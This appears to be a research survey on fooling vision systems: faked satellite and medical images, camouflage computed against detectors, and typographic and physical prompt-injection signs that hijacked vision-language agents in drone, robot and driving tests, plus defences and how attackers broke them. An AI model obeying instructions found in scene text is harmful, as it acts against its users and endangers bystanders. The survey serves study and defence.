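Later studies support the part of the result about people. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* cites a 2025 study by Tordjman and colleagues, in which 17 radiologists identified 41% of 264 synthetic chest X-rays without warning, and 75% when they knew that some were synthetic. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed radiologists X-rays from general-purpose image models by OpenAI and Google, which a forger can use without any medical data or training. Neither study tested the images on diagnostic software, so the evidence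 on machines still comes mainly from the one model from 2017.

### A city with another city's buildings

Satellite images suit forgers in one respect, which is that few people know what a real one should look like. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep fake geography*, could not get access to any existing fakes made with GANs, so they made their own. They used CycleGAN, a type of GAN that translates between two kinds of picture, here street maps and satellite images. One generator, G, turns a map into a satellite image, and a second, F, turns a satellite image into a map. Besides a critic for each, training uses a third term:

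E|F(G(x)) − x| + E|G(F(y)) − y|

This term is small only if a map x, turned into a satellite image and back again, comes out nearly unchanged. G therefore has to keep every road and building where the map puts it, but their appearance can vary. The team trained the model on Seattle and Beijing and gave it the map of Tacoma, Washington. According to the University of Washington's *A growing problem of deepfake geography* (2021), the Seattle version showed a Tacoma neighbourhood with low buildings and greenery, while the Beijing version had taller buildings that cast long dark shadows. The street plan was similar in both, so either image would match a map.

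(CycleGAN doesn't suit every forgery. Mirsky and colleagues tried it on CT scans first, and it could not add realistic tumours.)

The resulting collection has 4,032 real tiles, each covering a square kilometre, and as many fake ones. Zhao and colleagues' detector uses 26 hand-chosen measurements of colour, texture and fine detail. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it caught 91.9% of the fakes, and 82.7% of the tiles it flagged were fake. Half of the test tiles were fake, so it must also have flagged about 19% of the real ones. At the same rates, in an archive of 10,000 tiles with ten fakes, it would find about nine of the fakes and wrongly flag about 1,900 real tiles.

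Chen and colleagues' detector looks for the weakness in fine detail and made no errors on the same collection. When they added heavy noise to the tiles, its score, which accounts for both missed fakes and false alarms, fell to 96.1%. They trained and tested it on the output of a single GAN in three cities, and they say a harder test would need more GANs and more cities. *Deepfake Geography* (2025) used about 134,000 images and found that comparing distant parts of an image helped detection. Satellite images lack the facial cues that can reveal other deepfakes.

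A forger may also be able to fake supporting evidence. *Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* (2022) surveys models that convert images from one type of sensor into those of another. Someone who had faked a photograph could use such a model to try to make a matching radar image and fool an analyst who compares the two.

### Fake satellite images in the conflicts of 2025 and 2026

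Forged satellite images are older than generative models. *OSINT Field Notes #13* (Strick, 2026) describes one that Russian state television showed in 2014, of a fighter jet firing at the Malaysian airliner MH17, and another from the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, doctored to show damage at India's Adampur airbase. The number of forgeries grew in 2026 during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. The Decoder reports that The New York Times counted more than 110 AI-generated pictures and videos of all kinds in two weeks. Satellite companies were holding back images at the time (Planet Labs extended its delay from four days to two weeks), so outsiders had less to check the fakes against.

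The best-documented fake came from the Tehran Times, an English-language paper with links to the Iranian state. It posted "before and after" pictures of an American radar in Qatar that an Iranian drone had supposedly destroyed. DW's *Fact check* (2026) traced the first picture to a Google Earth image of a US naval base in Bahrain from February 2025. The second was a version of the same image altered with AI, which had changed the shape of some buildings. Dawn's *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* reported that a row of cars was parked in exactly the same places in both pictures. Iran had attacked the Bahrain base, and genuine satellite images showed the damage.

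Other fakes were made less carefully. One picture of burning oil fields in Qatar had the watermark of Google's Gemini in the corner. An account posing as the Chinese satellite-imagery company MizarVision posted an image of a refinery with several plumes of smoke, all at nearly the same stage, which suggested that somebody had copied one plume. After an attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, images circulated of the terminal on fire, and the satellite company Vantor used its own pictures to show that they were false.

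On 30 July 2026, Google added an image generator to Google Earth that let users zoom in on a place and type what they wanted to see there. The open-source investigator Henk van Ess requested images including a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater at a hospital in Gaza, and told NPR that the tool refused nothing (*Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*, 2026). In the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026), Matt Korda used the tool to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one. Google withdrew the feature on 31 July while it worked on stronger safeguards.

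The victims in all these reports are people: readers, social media users and sometimes editors. None of the reports describes a fake satellite image misleading an automated system. In March 2026 a fake picture spread of an Iranian airbase where American forces had supposedly bombed the painted outlines of fighter jets. Islam (2026), in *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, found that somebody had made it with Google's AI tools, so it is no evidence that painted aircraft fooled anyone. Bern (2026), in *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine*, describes Russian sources that use generated videos, also aimed at people, to claim ground their army has not taken.

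An armed force would have reasons to keep such a case secret, so the lack of a known one proves little. But a military system that searches satellite images normally gets them from the satellite's operator, so a picture posted on social media would not reach it. Korda, who is alarmed about fake satellite images, expects them to cause panic and sway opinion but thinks they are unlikely to influence targeting by themselves.

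Altered images could more plausibly reach an AI system through public maps. Strick describes a Russian military site near St Petersburg that was hidden on Yandex Maps, a Russian map service, under copied squares of forest. The squares repeat so obviously that a person notices them, and other map services show the buildings. A program that collects map tiles in bulk, to train a model or to compare with new images, might record the site as forest.

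### Natural-looking objects computed against a model

The forgers described so far didn't need to know anything about the model that would receive the picture. An attacker who knows the model can combine image generation with the calculations used to make adversarial patches, producing an object that looks natural to people but pushes the model towards a wrong label.

Brown and colleagues' method adjusts every pixel of a patch, which is why the result looks like nothing in particular. In the combined method the attacker leaves the pixels to a generator G and adjusts only its input z:

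ẑ = argmin_z ( E[ loss(f(A(G(z))), y) ] + λ·|z|² )

Here f is the model under attack, y is the label the attacker wants, and A places the object in a random scene at a random size and angle. The last term keeps z close to the values the generator was trained on, because unusual values produce distorted pictures. With a diffusion model, the attacker can instead nudge the picture towards y at each denoising step.

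Requiring a patch to look natural makes the attack weaker. An attacker can adjust 30,000 numbers in a colour patch of 100 by 100 pixels, but only 512 in the input to a typical GAN, and the result must be an image the generator can produce. If no ordinary-looking picture of a dog hides its wearer from a detector, the attacker must either accept a weak effect or reduce λ and accept a strange-looking dog.

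The success of these attacks is also easy to overestimate. If the search starts from a tank and ends at something that really looks like a lorry, the label "lorry" is correct and there has been no attack. Small pixel changes can hardly turn one object into another, but a generator can, so people have to label the results too. A fair test also needs a control that puts ordinary pictures from the same generator in the same places, because any picture of a dog might hide some people from the detector just by covering them, as Thys and colleagues' random noise did.

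The same calculation works against generative models, because a face-swapping program has to read a face before it can copy it. The face-protection papers of 2025 and 2026 use this to change a photograph slightly, so that matchers no longer recognise the person photographed in swaps made from it. *FaceSwapGuard* computed the change on ArcFace, and it transferred to two other services. The share of swaps matched to the person photographed fell from 49.9% to 0.3% on Baidu's service and from 86.4% to 21.5% on Face++. *ID-Eraser* (2026) lowered Tencent's average similarity score from 76.48 to 35.61. In *NullSwap*'s comparison, four earlier methods had little effect, leaving the average rate of correct matches at about 86%, against 88.5% with no protection, while its own method reduced the rate to 56.5%.

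### Whether a more robust classifier would help

If a convincing fake shows a tank, the label "tank" is right about the picture. This suggests that a better classifier cannot help, and robustness, as researchers define it, even works in the forger's favour. Let r be a real photograph of a tank in a field and s a fake of the same scene in which no pixel differs from r by more than ε. A classifier is robust at r if it gives the same label to every image within ε of r. A robust classifier that labels r "tank" must therefore label s "tank" as well, because its developers trained it to ignore the faint differences that might have exposed the fake.

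A forgery detector needs the opposite training. Chen and colleagues' detector relies on fine detail that people can't see, and it did somewhat worse when noise covered that detail. One set of labels cannot easily train a system to recognize both what a picture shows and where it came from, which is a reason to check the two separately.

The face matcher results fit this argument. Of the two matchers Korshunov and Marcel tested, Facenet was more accurate on genuine faces and also accepted more of the swaps. Two matchers are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, since a matcher that is better at recognising someone's features will also recognise them in a good copy.

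The argument is weaker for poor fakes. Facenet and VGG also accepted most of the 64-pixel swaps, and a careful person might have noticed something wrong with those faces. Korshunov and Marcel did not test human viewers. The pasted tumours raise the same doubt, because a radiologist rejected every one and nobody knows how the software would have classified them. If a person can see the forgery in the pixels and the model does not detect it, better training could close some of the gap, though the model would have to learn to output "altered" as well as "match" or "cancer".

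An optimised object involves both kinds of failure. Suppose someone inserts a generated tank into an aerial photograph of a field and computes its camouflage so that the detector reports a lorry. A more robust detector could recognise the tank despite the camouflage, but it would still be wrong, because there is no tank in the field.

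## Written words in view of models that read (from 2021)

Computing a patch or a camouflage pattern takes time and usually requires a copy of the model. In 2021 OpenAI reported that a paper label could make its model CLIP misclassify an object without any such computation. CLIP was trained on pictures paired with text from the web. When researchers taped a label reading "iPod" to an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, with higher confidence than it had shown for the plain apple, according to Gizmodo. This is a misreading rather than a forged input, because a person still sees an apple with a note on it.

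Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units inside CLIP that respond to an idea in any form. One responds to a picture of a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, so writing dollar signs over a picture of a dog made CLIP label it a piggy bank. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* called these errors typographic attacks and noted that they need "no more technology than pen and paper".

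### One space for pictures and captions

CLIP has two encoders. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, u, and the other turns a caption into a list of the same length, v. The similarity of the two is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u|·|v|)

*Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) describes how CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of pictures and text. Training raised the similarity of each picture to its own caption and lowered its similarity to the other captions in the same batch. This put pictures and captions in one shared space. To classify a picture, a developer writes a caption for each possible label, such as "a photo of an apple", and CLIP chooses the caption nearest the picture. The developer can add a new label without retraining the model.

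The scores in this example are invented:

| Picture | "a photo of an apple" | "a photo of an iPod" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.30 | 0.20 | Apple |
| Apple with the note | 0.27 | 0.32 | iPod |

Multiplying the scores by a constant (50 here, also invented) and applying softmax gives the apple 99% in the first row and the iPod 92% in the second. The note hardly lowered the apple's score but raised the iPod's above it. CLIP was also given no caption such as "an apple with a note on it", and people soon found that better-worded captions prevented many of these errors.

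The note raises the iPod's score because recognising printed words helps in training. A web picture of a boxed product often has the product's name both on the box and in the caption. If this explanation is right, changing the training pictures should change the weakness. *Less is More* (2023) describes removing regions of text from the training pictures to make CLIP more robust. In *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues compared copies of one CLIP design trained on different collections. A copy trained on an unfiltered collection named the object correctly in 88.7% of pictures that contained a misleading word. The figure fell to 71.2% for a copy trained only on the picture-caption pairs from that collection that OpenAI's CLIP had selected as the best matches. The smaller amount of data cannot explain the fall, because a copy trained on pairs selected by their captions got 91.8%.

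### When the word competes with the object

Westerhoff and colleagues' main test uses 1,162 photographs of everyday objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The model must choose between the object's name and the word, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For comparison, the team blanked out the notes in a second copy of every photograph. Across 99 CLIP-type models, the handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. Larger models among them did no better than small ones.

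The team also tested vision–language models, many of which use a CLIP-type encoder to supply the image to a language model:

| Model | Blank note | Misleading word |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 13 billion | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34 billion | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion | 98.9% | 71.0% |
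| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 99.5% | 96.8% |

All three LLaVA models use the CLIP encoder in the first row, which chose the written word about two-thirds of the time. A larger language model can evidently make up for much of the encoder's weakness, but size is not the only factor, since Llama 3.2 did worse than a model less than half as large.

These attacks work through the meaning of the words, whereas an adversarial patch depends on the details of its pattern. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) altered only the inserted text in 600 attacked pictures. Two mid-sized models answered 57.1% of questions correctly on the attacked pictures and 88.9% on clean ones. Blurring, rotating or shrinking the text, or changing its font or contrast, raised the score only to 64.6%. Removing the text or changing its meaning raised the score to 86.6%. The text had the most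 effect when it related to the user's question.

Words in a picture can also affect whether a model judges it to be genuine. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) describes attacks on models that detect generated images. To test the reverse effect, the researchers took 100 pictures that a detector had misclassified and added text supporting the correct answer. This corrected up to 74% of one detector's errors, compared with 38% for random text.

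### From evidence to instruction

CLIP can treat a written word only as evidence about what a picture shows. A vision–language model also follows instructions, and it receives the user's request and the words in the picture together, with nothing that reliably marks whose words they are. If it controls a machine, someone who puts up a sign may be able to influence what the machine does. (The hidden text that Trail of Bits revealed by resizing pictures exploited the same weakness, but through an uploaded file.)

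Even a word that a robot treats only as evidence can lead to a wrong action. Iranmanesh and Liu simulated a household robot and put stickers bearing the name of the object it was looking for near other things. The attack succeeded in 67.8% of 59 trials, and in some the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. The robot stored the false label in its map of the room, so the error persisted after the sticker was out of view. The team chose the 59 trials from 1,199 because their failures clearly came from the stickers, so the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary use. They had also added CLIP to the robot themselves, and reasoned, without testing, that words would not fool its original detector.

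Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested signs on three simulated agents. One chose a roof for a drone's emergency landing, another searched drone video for a car that the user had described, and the third drove a car. A program searched for wording and colours that worked across many pictures of a scene, and the team then tried the signs on new pictures. The attacker could query the model and knew its standing instructions, but not its weights. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that the attacker wanted:

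| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL2.5, a much smaller model, often gave the attacker's answer even with no sign present, so the sign accounts for only about 18 points of its driving result. The tasks also differ, because the writing in the car search was false evidence that made a decoy look like the car the police wanted, while the sign in the driving task was an order.

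The team then printed signs to test on a small robot car with another vehicle blocking its way. GPT-4o generated a command to go forward in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with one beside it. One answer mentioned the risk of a collision but still advised moving forward, citing the sign. The wording mattered more than the colours. With poorly chosen words, the roof attack on GPT-4o worked 6.3% of the time even after the program had optimised the sign's appearance. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked in the driving task, so bystanders may not understand the instructions on them.

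### Reading a sign and obeying it

A model may recognise every word on a sign and still disregard it. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) first asked seven models to copy out text written on pictures, and most found it more than 80% of the time. The team then gave the models explicit orders to edit a picture or handle household objects, while small text in a corner of the picture contradicted them. Some of these messages were harmful, while others were useful, such as a notice that a microwave was out of order.

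In the team's comparison of models without added defences, GPT-4o followed 8.0% of the misleading messages and 65.0% of the helpful ones. GPT-5, a newer model, followed none of the misleading messages and only 3.7% of the helpful ones. GPT-5 resisted the attacks well, but a robot that ignores warning notices is also unsafe.

GPT-4o's 8.0% is far below its results in Burbano and colleagues' tests. In those tests, the user asked an open question, such as what the car should do next, and a sign could help answer it. Chang and colleagues' text had to override an order the user had already given, and the basic version of that text was not optimised.

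Published success rates also depend on what researchers count as success. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counted any response that contained the attacker's chosen word, so a model that merely reported what the sign said could count as hijacked. By this measure, printed instructions succeeded against GPT-4o in 95% of navigation tests on a real ground vehicle. *Devil in the Lens* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used stricter rules. In its navigation test, for example, an attack counted only if the model gave the wrong direction without attributing it to the text. With photographs from smart glasses, the success rate against GPT-4o across six tasks was 26.2% at a distance of one metre. The signs and tasks also differed between the two papers, so the scoring explains only part of the gap.

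A low success rate can also mean that a model reads badly. Ling and colleagues' attack worked only 16% to 35% of the time in simulation on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they suggest that the model was poor at interpreting text in pictures. Distance also lowers the success rate for all models. On the ground vehicle, GPT-4o's rate fell from 93% at one metre to 36% at five, and to 12% when the camera viewed the sign from 60 degrees to one side.

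### Larger and newer models

Li and colleagues tested 12 models on more than 200 photographs, with printed instructions placed in real rooms. These are some of the success rates:

| Model | Sign at 1 metre | Sign at 2.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion | 26.2% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion | 66.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 28.6% |
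| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Among the Qwen models, the largest and newest was the easiest to hijack. The newer Gemini and Claude models did slightly better than the older ones at one metre and slightly worse at 2.5 metres. Results varied much more between companies than between successive versions, which suggests that training matters more than age.

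This result can be reconciled with the sticky-note test, where larger language models usually helped, because the two tests measure different abilities. To name an object, a model has to distinguish it from the word written beside it, and a better language model helps. To resist a written instruction, it has to recognise that the words do not come from the user. A more capable model is better at reading small print and following instructions, so it may become easier to hijack unless its developers have trained it to treat text in the scene as untrusted.

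None of these experiments covers the leading models of late 2026. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models researchers now use to control robots, but it reports no attacks on them. It is encouraging that GPT-5 did not follow misleading text, but the test used small and mostly simple messages. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) reports that text drawn into the pictures was still an effective shortcut in a 2026 competition to attack driving models.

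### Where armed forces might use such models

Small military drones often carry simpler detectors, which choose from a fixed list of labels such as "truck" or "person" and accept no instructions. Such a detector processes lettering on a roof only as a visual pattern. The lettering might disturb it as any unusual marking might, but the detector cannot follow a written order. Burbano and colleagues likewise say that command hijacking becomes possible only when a vision–language model is added.

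The drones in their experiments were research systems in simulation. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on drones that follow spoken or written requests, and describes a field still concerned with simulators, datasets and the move from simulation to real flight. None of this work documents a weapon in service that is directed by such a model. Large models are also hard to fit on a small drone. Ling and colleagues' vehicle sent its pictures to a server over a link that jamming could cut in a war.

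Searching stored images is a more likely use. When an analyst types "fuel truck", a CLIP-type system ranks pictures by their similarity to the phrase, so a visible word could move the wrong picture up the list. But the word would have to be legible from above. If a letter needs to be about ten pixels tall, a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels requires letters about three metres tall, which any analyst who opened the picture could also read.

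## Defences and how they held up (2014 to 2026)

Since 2014, researchers have tried to make vision models harder to fool. Most of their defences failed when attacked by someone who understood how they worked. The ones that lasted protect against narrowly defined changes, and they usually reduce accuracy or require more computing time.

### Training on attacked pictures

When Goodfellow and colleagues published the fast gradient sign method in 2014, they also proposed a defence: attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered pictures. This is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues later wrote it as

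min_θ E_(x,y)[ max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training picture, y for its correct label and S for the set of changes an attacker may make, such as up to 8 brightness steps per pixel. The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change δ that raises the loss L most. The outer part is the developer's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst loss low on average. Suppose a picture of a dog has a loss of 0.2 unchanged and 2.3 after the worst permitted change. Ordinary training would adjust the weights little for this picture because 0.2 is already low, but adversarial training would adjust them to reduce the 2.3.

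Nobody can find the exact worst change for a large network, so the training software approximates it with projected gradient descent. If that takes ten steps, each round of training needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. Mądry and colleagues also found that the network must be much larger than ordinary classification requires. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their model labelled 46% of pictures correctly under the strongest attacks they tried.

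The defence also lowers accuracy on pictures that nobody has altered. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this for 186 adversarially trained models published between 2018 and 2024. These are the averages for three of the four groups:

| Test pictures | Permitted change per pixel | Correct, unaltered | Correct, under attack | Accuracy lost against the same design with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
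| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8 steps | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 steps | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4 steps | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The last column includes only models for which Bunzel found an ordinary accuracy for the same design. Newer models do better. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.3% under attack. But a buyer could also choose a different design, and the average loss on ImageNet compared with the best ordinary classifier is 17.9 points.

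Ilyas and colleagues' account of adversarial examples suggests that accuracy falls because the model learns to ignore features that are useful but fragile.

Adversarial training assumes that the attacker will make only the kinds of changes used in training. A model trained to resist faint changes across the whole image gains little protection from a printed patch, which can alter a small area as strongly as the attacker likes. The developer could train on patches too, but would have to anticipate their size and type. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, the report of an expert workshop, that fixing a newly discovered weakness may require expensive retraining or lower performance on ordinary inputs, and may not be feasible at all. They expect some organisations to keep using models with known weaknesses.

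### Defences that only hid the gradient

Researchers looked for less demanding remedies, such as cleaning up each picture before the model receives it or adding randomness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their defence withstood white-box attacks, but none offered a proof. Seven of the defences worked mainly by making the gradient useless to an attacker, which left the underlying model easy to fool.

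To see how this can happen, suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 10. Raising a pixel from 122 to 123 then has no effect, because the model receives 120 either way. The gradient is zero, and an attack that follows the gradient has nowhere to go. Yet raising the pixel to 126 changes the model's input to 130, so harmful changes still exist. If g is the rounding step and f the classifier, the attacker can use the approximation

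∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, calculated at g(x)

The attacker rounds the picture, calculates the gradient for the rounded version and applies it to the original as if there had been no rounding. The gradient's direction is slightly wrong each time, but it is good enough for the attack to work over many steps.

Randomness fails for a similar reason. If a defence resizes or shifts each picture at random, a single gradient calculation is unreliable, but an attacker can get a reliable gradient by averaging over many random versions. Athalye and colleagues had used the same averaging to make a classifier mistake a turtle for a rifle from many angles. A third group of defences ran the picture through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient became too small or too large to use. The team avoided this by restating the problem in variables that bypass the chain.

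These attacks completely defeated six of the seven defences, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9%. The seventh kept 55% accuracy on simple handwritten digits. These figures are for each method alone, although some of the papers had recommended combining their method with adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, also among the nine defences, kept 47% accuracy, close to what its inventors had reported.

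Athalye and colleagues list signs that a test has overrated a defence. One is that some pictures keep their correct labels even when the attacker may change pixels without limit. Such an attacker can replace the whole picture, so the attack is failing for technical reasons. Other signs are that a one-step attack succeeds more often than a multi-step one, or that an attacker who can't see inside the model succeeds more often than one who can.

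Many developers followed the advice to attack their own defences before publishing, but their tests often missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences, all of which their developers had already tested with attacks meant to be adapted to them. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and the team concluded that this kind of testing cannot be automated.

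One recent type of defence gives the model spare "dummy" labels, which are the easiest wrong answers for an attack to reach. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) explains that a standard attack stops once the model gives the picture a dummy label, which does the defender no harm. The defence therefore looks stronger than it is until someone designs an attack that avoids the dummy labels.

An attacker needs only one attack that works, so a good score on a standard test is weak evidence that a defence is secure. It is much better evidence if capable people who knew exactly how the defence worked tried to break it and could not. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions*, a 2023 National Academies study for the US Air Force, found that defences built against known attacks were not effective against novel ones.

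### Masking out a patch

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits can change the classifier's answer for a particular picture. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a certified defence against patches that works with any classifier. It masks parts of the picture with blank squares and compares the classifier's answers.

The defence places its masks so that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the attacker puts it. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch of up to 32 by 32 (about 2% of the area), it uses 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels in a 6 by 6 grid. Neighbouring masks start at most 33 pixels apart, so they overlap by at least 31 pixels, and a patch that extends past the far edge of one mask fits inside the next.

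Suppose the picture shows a dog and the patch makes the classifier report "cat". The defence then works as follows:

1. It makes 36 copies, each with one mask, and classifies them all. In most copies the patch is still visible and the answer is "cat". One mask hides the patch, and the answer is "dog". Another hides the dog's face but not the patch, and the answer is "fox".
2. It takes each copy that disagreed with the majority and adds every mask in turn as a second one. The patch is already gone from the "dog" copy, so all 36 versions give "dog", and the defence returns that label.
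3. The "fox" copy still contains the patch. When a second mask covers it, the answer changes. The versions disagree, so the defence rejects "fox".

On a picture without a patch, the first 36 answers usually agree, and the defence returns the shared answer. If they disagree but no minority answer passes the second round, it returns the majority answer.

The proof requires only that the classifier label the unpatched picture correctly under every possible pair of masks. With 36 masks there are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 pairs, counting each mask paired with itself. If this condition holds, the defence cannot return a wrong label. The first round cannot agree unanimously on a wrong label, because the copy whose mask hides the patch gets the correct one. A wrong label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and breaks the agreement. Nor can a wrong label be returned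 as the majority answer, because the correctly labelled copy would have passed the second round first. The proof holds whatever the patch looks like and however much the attacker knows.

With a modern classifier, the condition held for 62.1% of ImageNet test pictures, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier defence. Accuracy on unpatched pictures was 83.9%, less than a percentage point below the same classifier's accuracy without the defence. The proof does not cover the other 37.9% of pictures, though they may still be hard to attack.

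The guarantee doesn't depend on what the patch shows, so it also covers a handwritten note that fits inside a mask, at least for a model that chooses one label per picture.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof holds only if the patch is no larger than the defender assumed. Defending against larger patches requires larger masks, which hide more of the picture. Xiang and colleagues certified 46.1% of pictures against a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5% against one of 112 by 112. Splitting the patch also helps the attacker. On a sample of 500 pictures, they certified 63.2% against one patch covering 2% of the picture, but only 45.8% against two patches of 1% each.

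The masks must also leave enough of the object to recognise. ImageNet photographs mostly show one large object, whereas a small detail often decides the meaning of a traffic sign. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) found that PatchCleanser certified only 1.7% to 4.8% of German traffic signs with normally trained classifiers. One mask could hide the digits of a speed limit, making 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same. Under actual patch attacks, the defence lowered accuracy, from 76.6% to 74.6% for the larger model. Training the classifiers on masked signs raised the certified share to between 53.5% and 60.0%. The problem may be worse for vehicles in aerial images, because a mask that covers a whole vehicle leaves nothing to recognise, however well the developers train the model.

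Developers work out certificates in advance because each one applies to an unpatched picture with a known label, but a system in use may receive pictures that are already patched. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that defences of this type cannot certify a picture that already contains a successful patch. Certification requires the masked and unmasked versions to receive the same label, and a successful patch makes the labels differ. The defence may still return the right label, but the operator has no guarantee that it is right. The method introduced in *MRCert* uses up to four masks at once and certified 24.8% of patched pictures in an ImageNet test with patches covering 2% of the image.

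That ability lowers the share of ordinary pictures it certifies, as the recent figures for a 2% patch on ImageNet show:

| Defence | What it guarantees | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser (2021) | Correct label | 62.1% |
| CertMask (2025) | Correct label, according to its developers | 75.5% |
| HiCert (2025) | An alarm if a patch changes the label | 70.1% to 73.6% |
| PatchCURE, as Zhou and colleagues tested it (2026) | Correct label | 53.4% |
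| MRCert (2026) | Correct label, with certificates for some patched pictures | 39.5% |

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure, 75.5%. Its defence needs only one round of masking, in which each possible patch is hidden by six masks. If the answers for the masked images disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label. The paper's theorems show that the masks cover every patch position, but that alone does not rule out an attacker who knows the voting rule and designs a patch to make a wrong label appear exactly six times. The 75.5% therefore has less support than the 62.1% for PatchCleanser, whose proof covers the whole decision.

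*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes HiCert, which offers a weaker guarantee because it may raise an alarm instead of giving an answer. An alarm is useful if a person can look at the picture, but an attacker could trigger alarms constantly and leave an autonomous machine without an answer. The two rival defences that Zhou and colleagues compared with their own, including PatchCURE, certified nothing against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels.

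All of these methods label whole pictures. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give a picture several labels. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes ObjectSeeker, a defence for object detectors that runs an ordinary detector on masked images to recover objects that a patch has hidden (false negatives). It raised the certified share by 10 to 40 percentage points over earlier work, while performance on clean images fell by about 1%. False positives are harder to handle this way, because a mask removes a real truck just as it removes a pasted one.

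Video is even harder to defend because PatchCleanser took about 0.67 seconds per picture in its most accurate setting, while a camera running at 30 frames a second delivers a new frame every 0.03 seconds. Xiang and colleagues suggest defending only some frames, but an attacker who learned which ones could target the rest. Lyu and colleagues leave certified defences for video to future work.

Randomised smoothing, the usual method for certifying a classifier against faint changes to the whole picture, classifies many copies of the picture with random noise added and takes a vote. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that the method takes a great deal of computation, and that changes larger than it can certify against are typically still too small for a person to notice. The paper concludes that no current defence is at once scalable, provable and robust in practice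 against the range of attacks that deployed systems face.

### Detecting forgeries

Forensic detectors are designed to distinguish photographs from generated pictures. Developers usually train them on both, and the detectors learn the traces that particular generators leave, such as the faint repeating patterns of some GANs.

These traces change with each new generator. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020, the best accuracy was about 83% on the public test videos but 65% on a hidden set with unfamiliar material. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023) partly explained the problem by showing that a detector trained on one GAN had learned to look for that GAN's traces and treated everything without them as real, including pictures from diffusion models. Using general-purpose features from CLIP, which was not trained to detect fakes, raised accuracy on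 unseen kinds of generator by about 26 percentage points. Even so, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) found that open-source detectors did much worse on fakes that had circulated online in 2024 than on older test collections.

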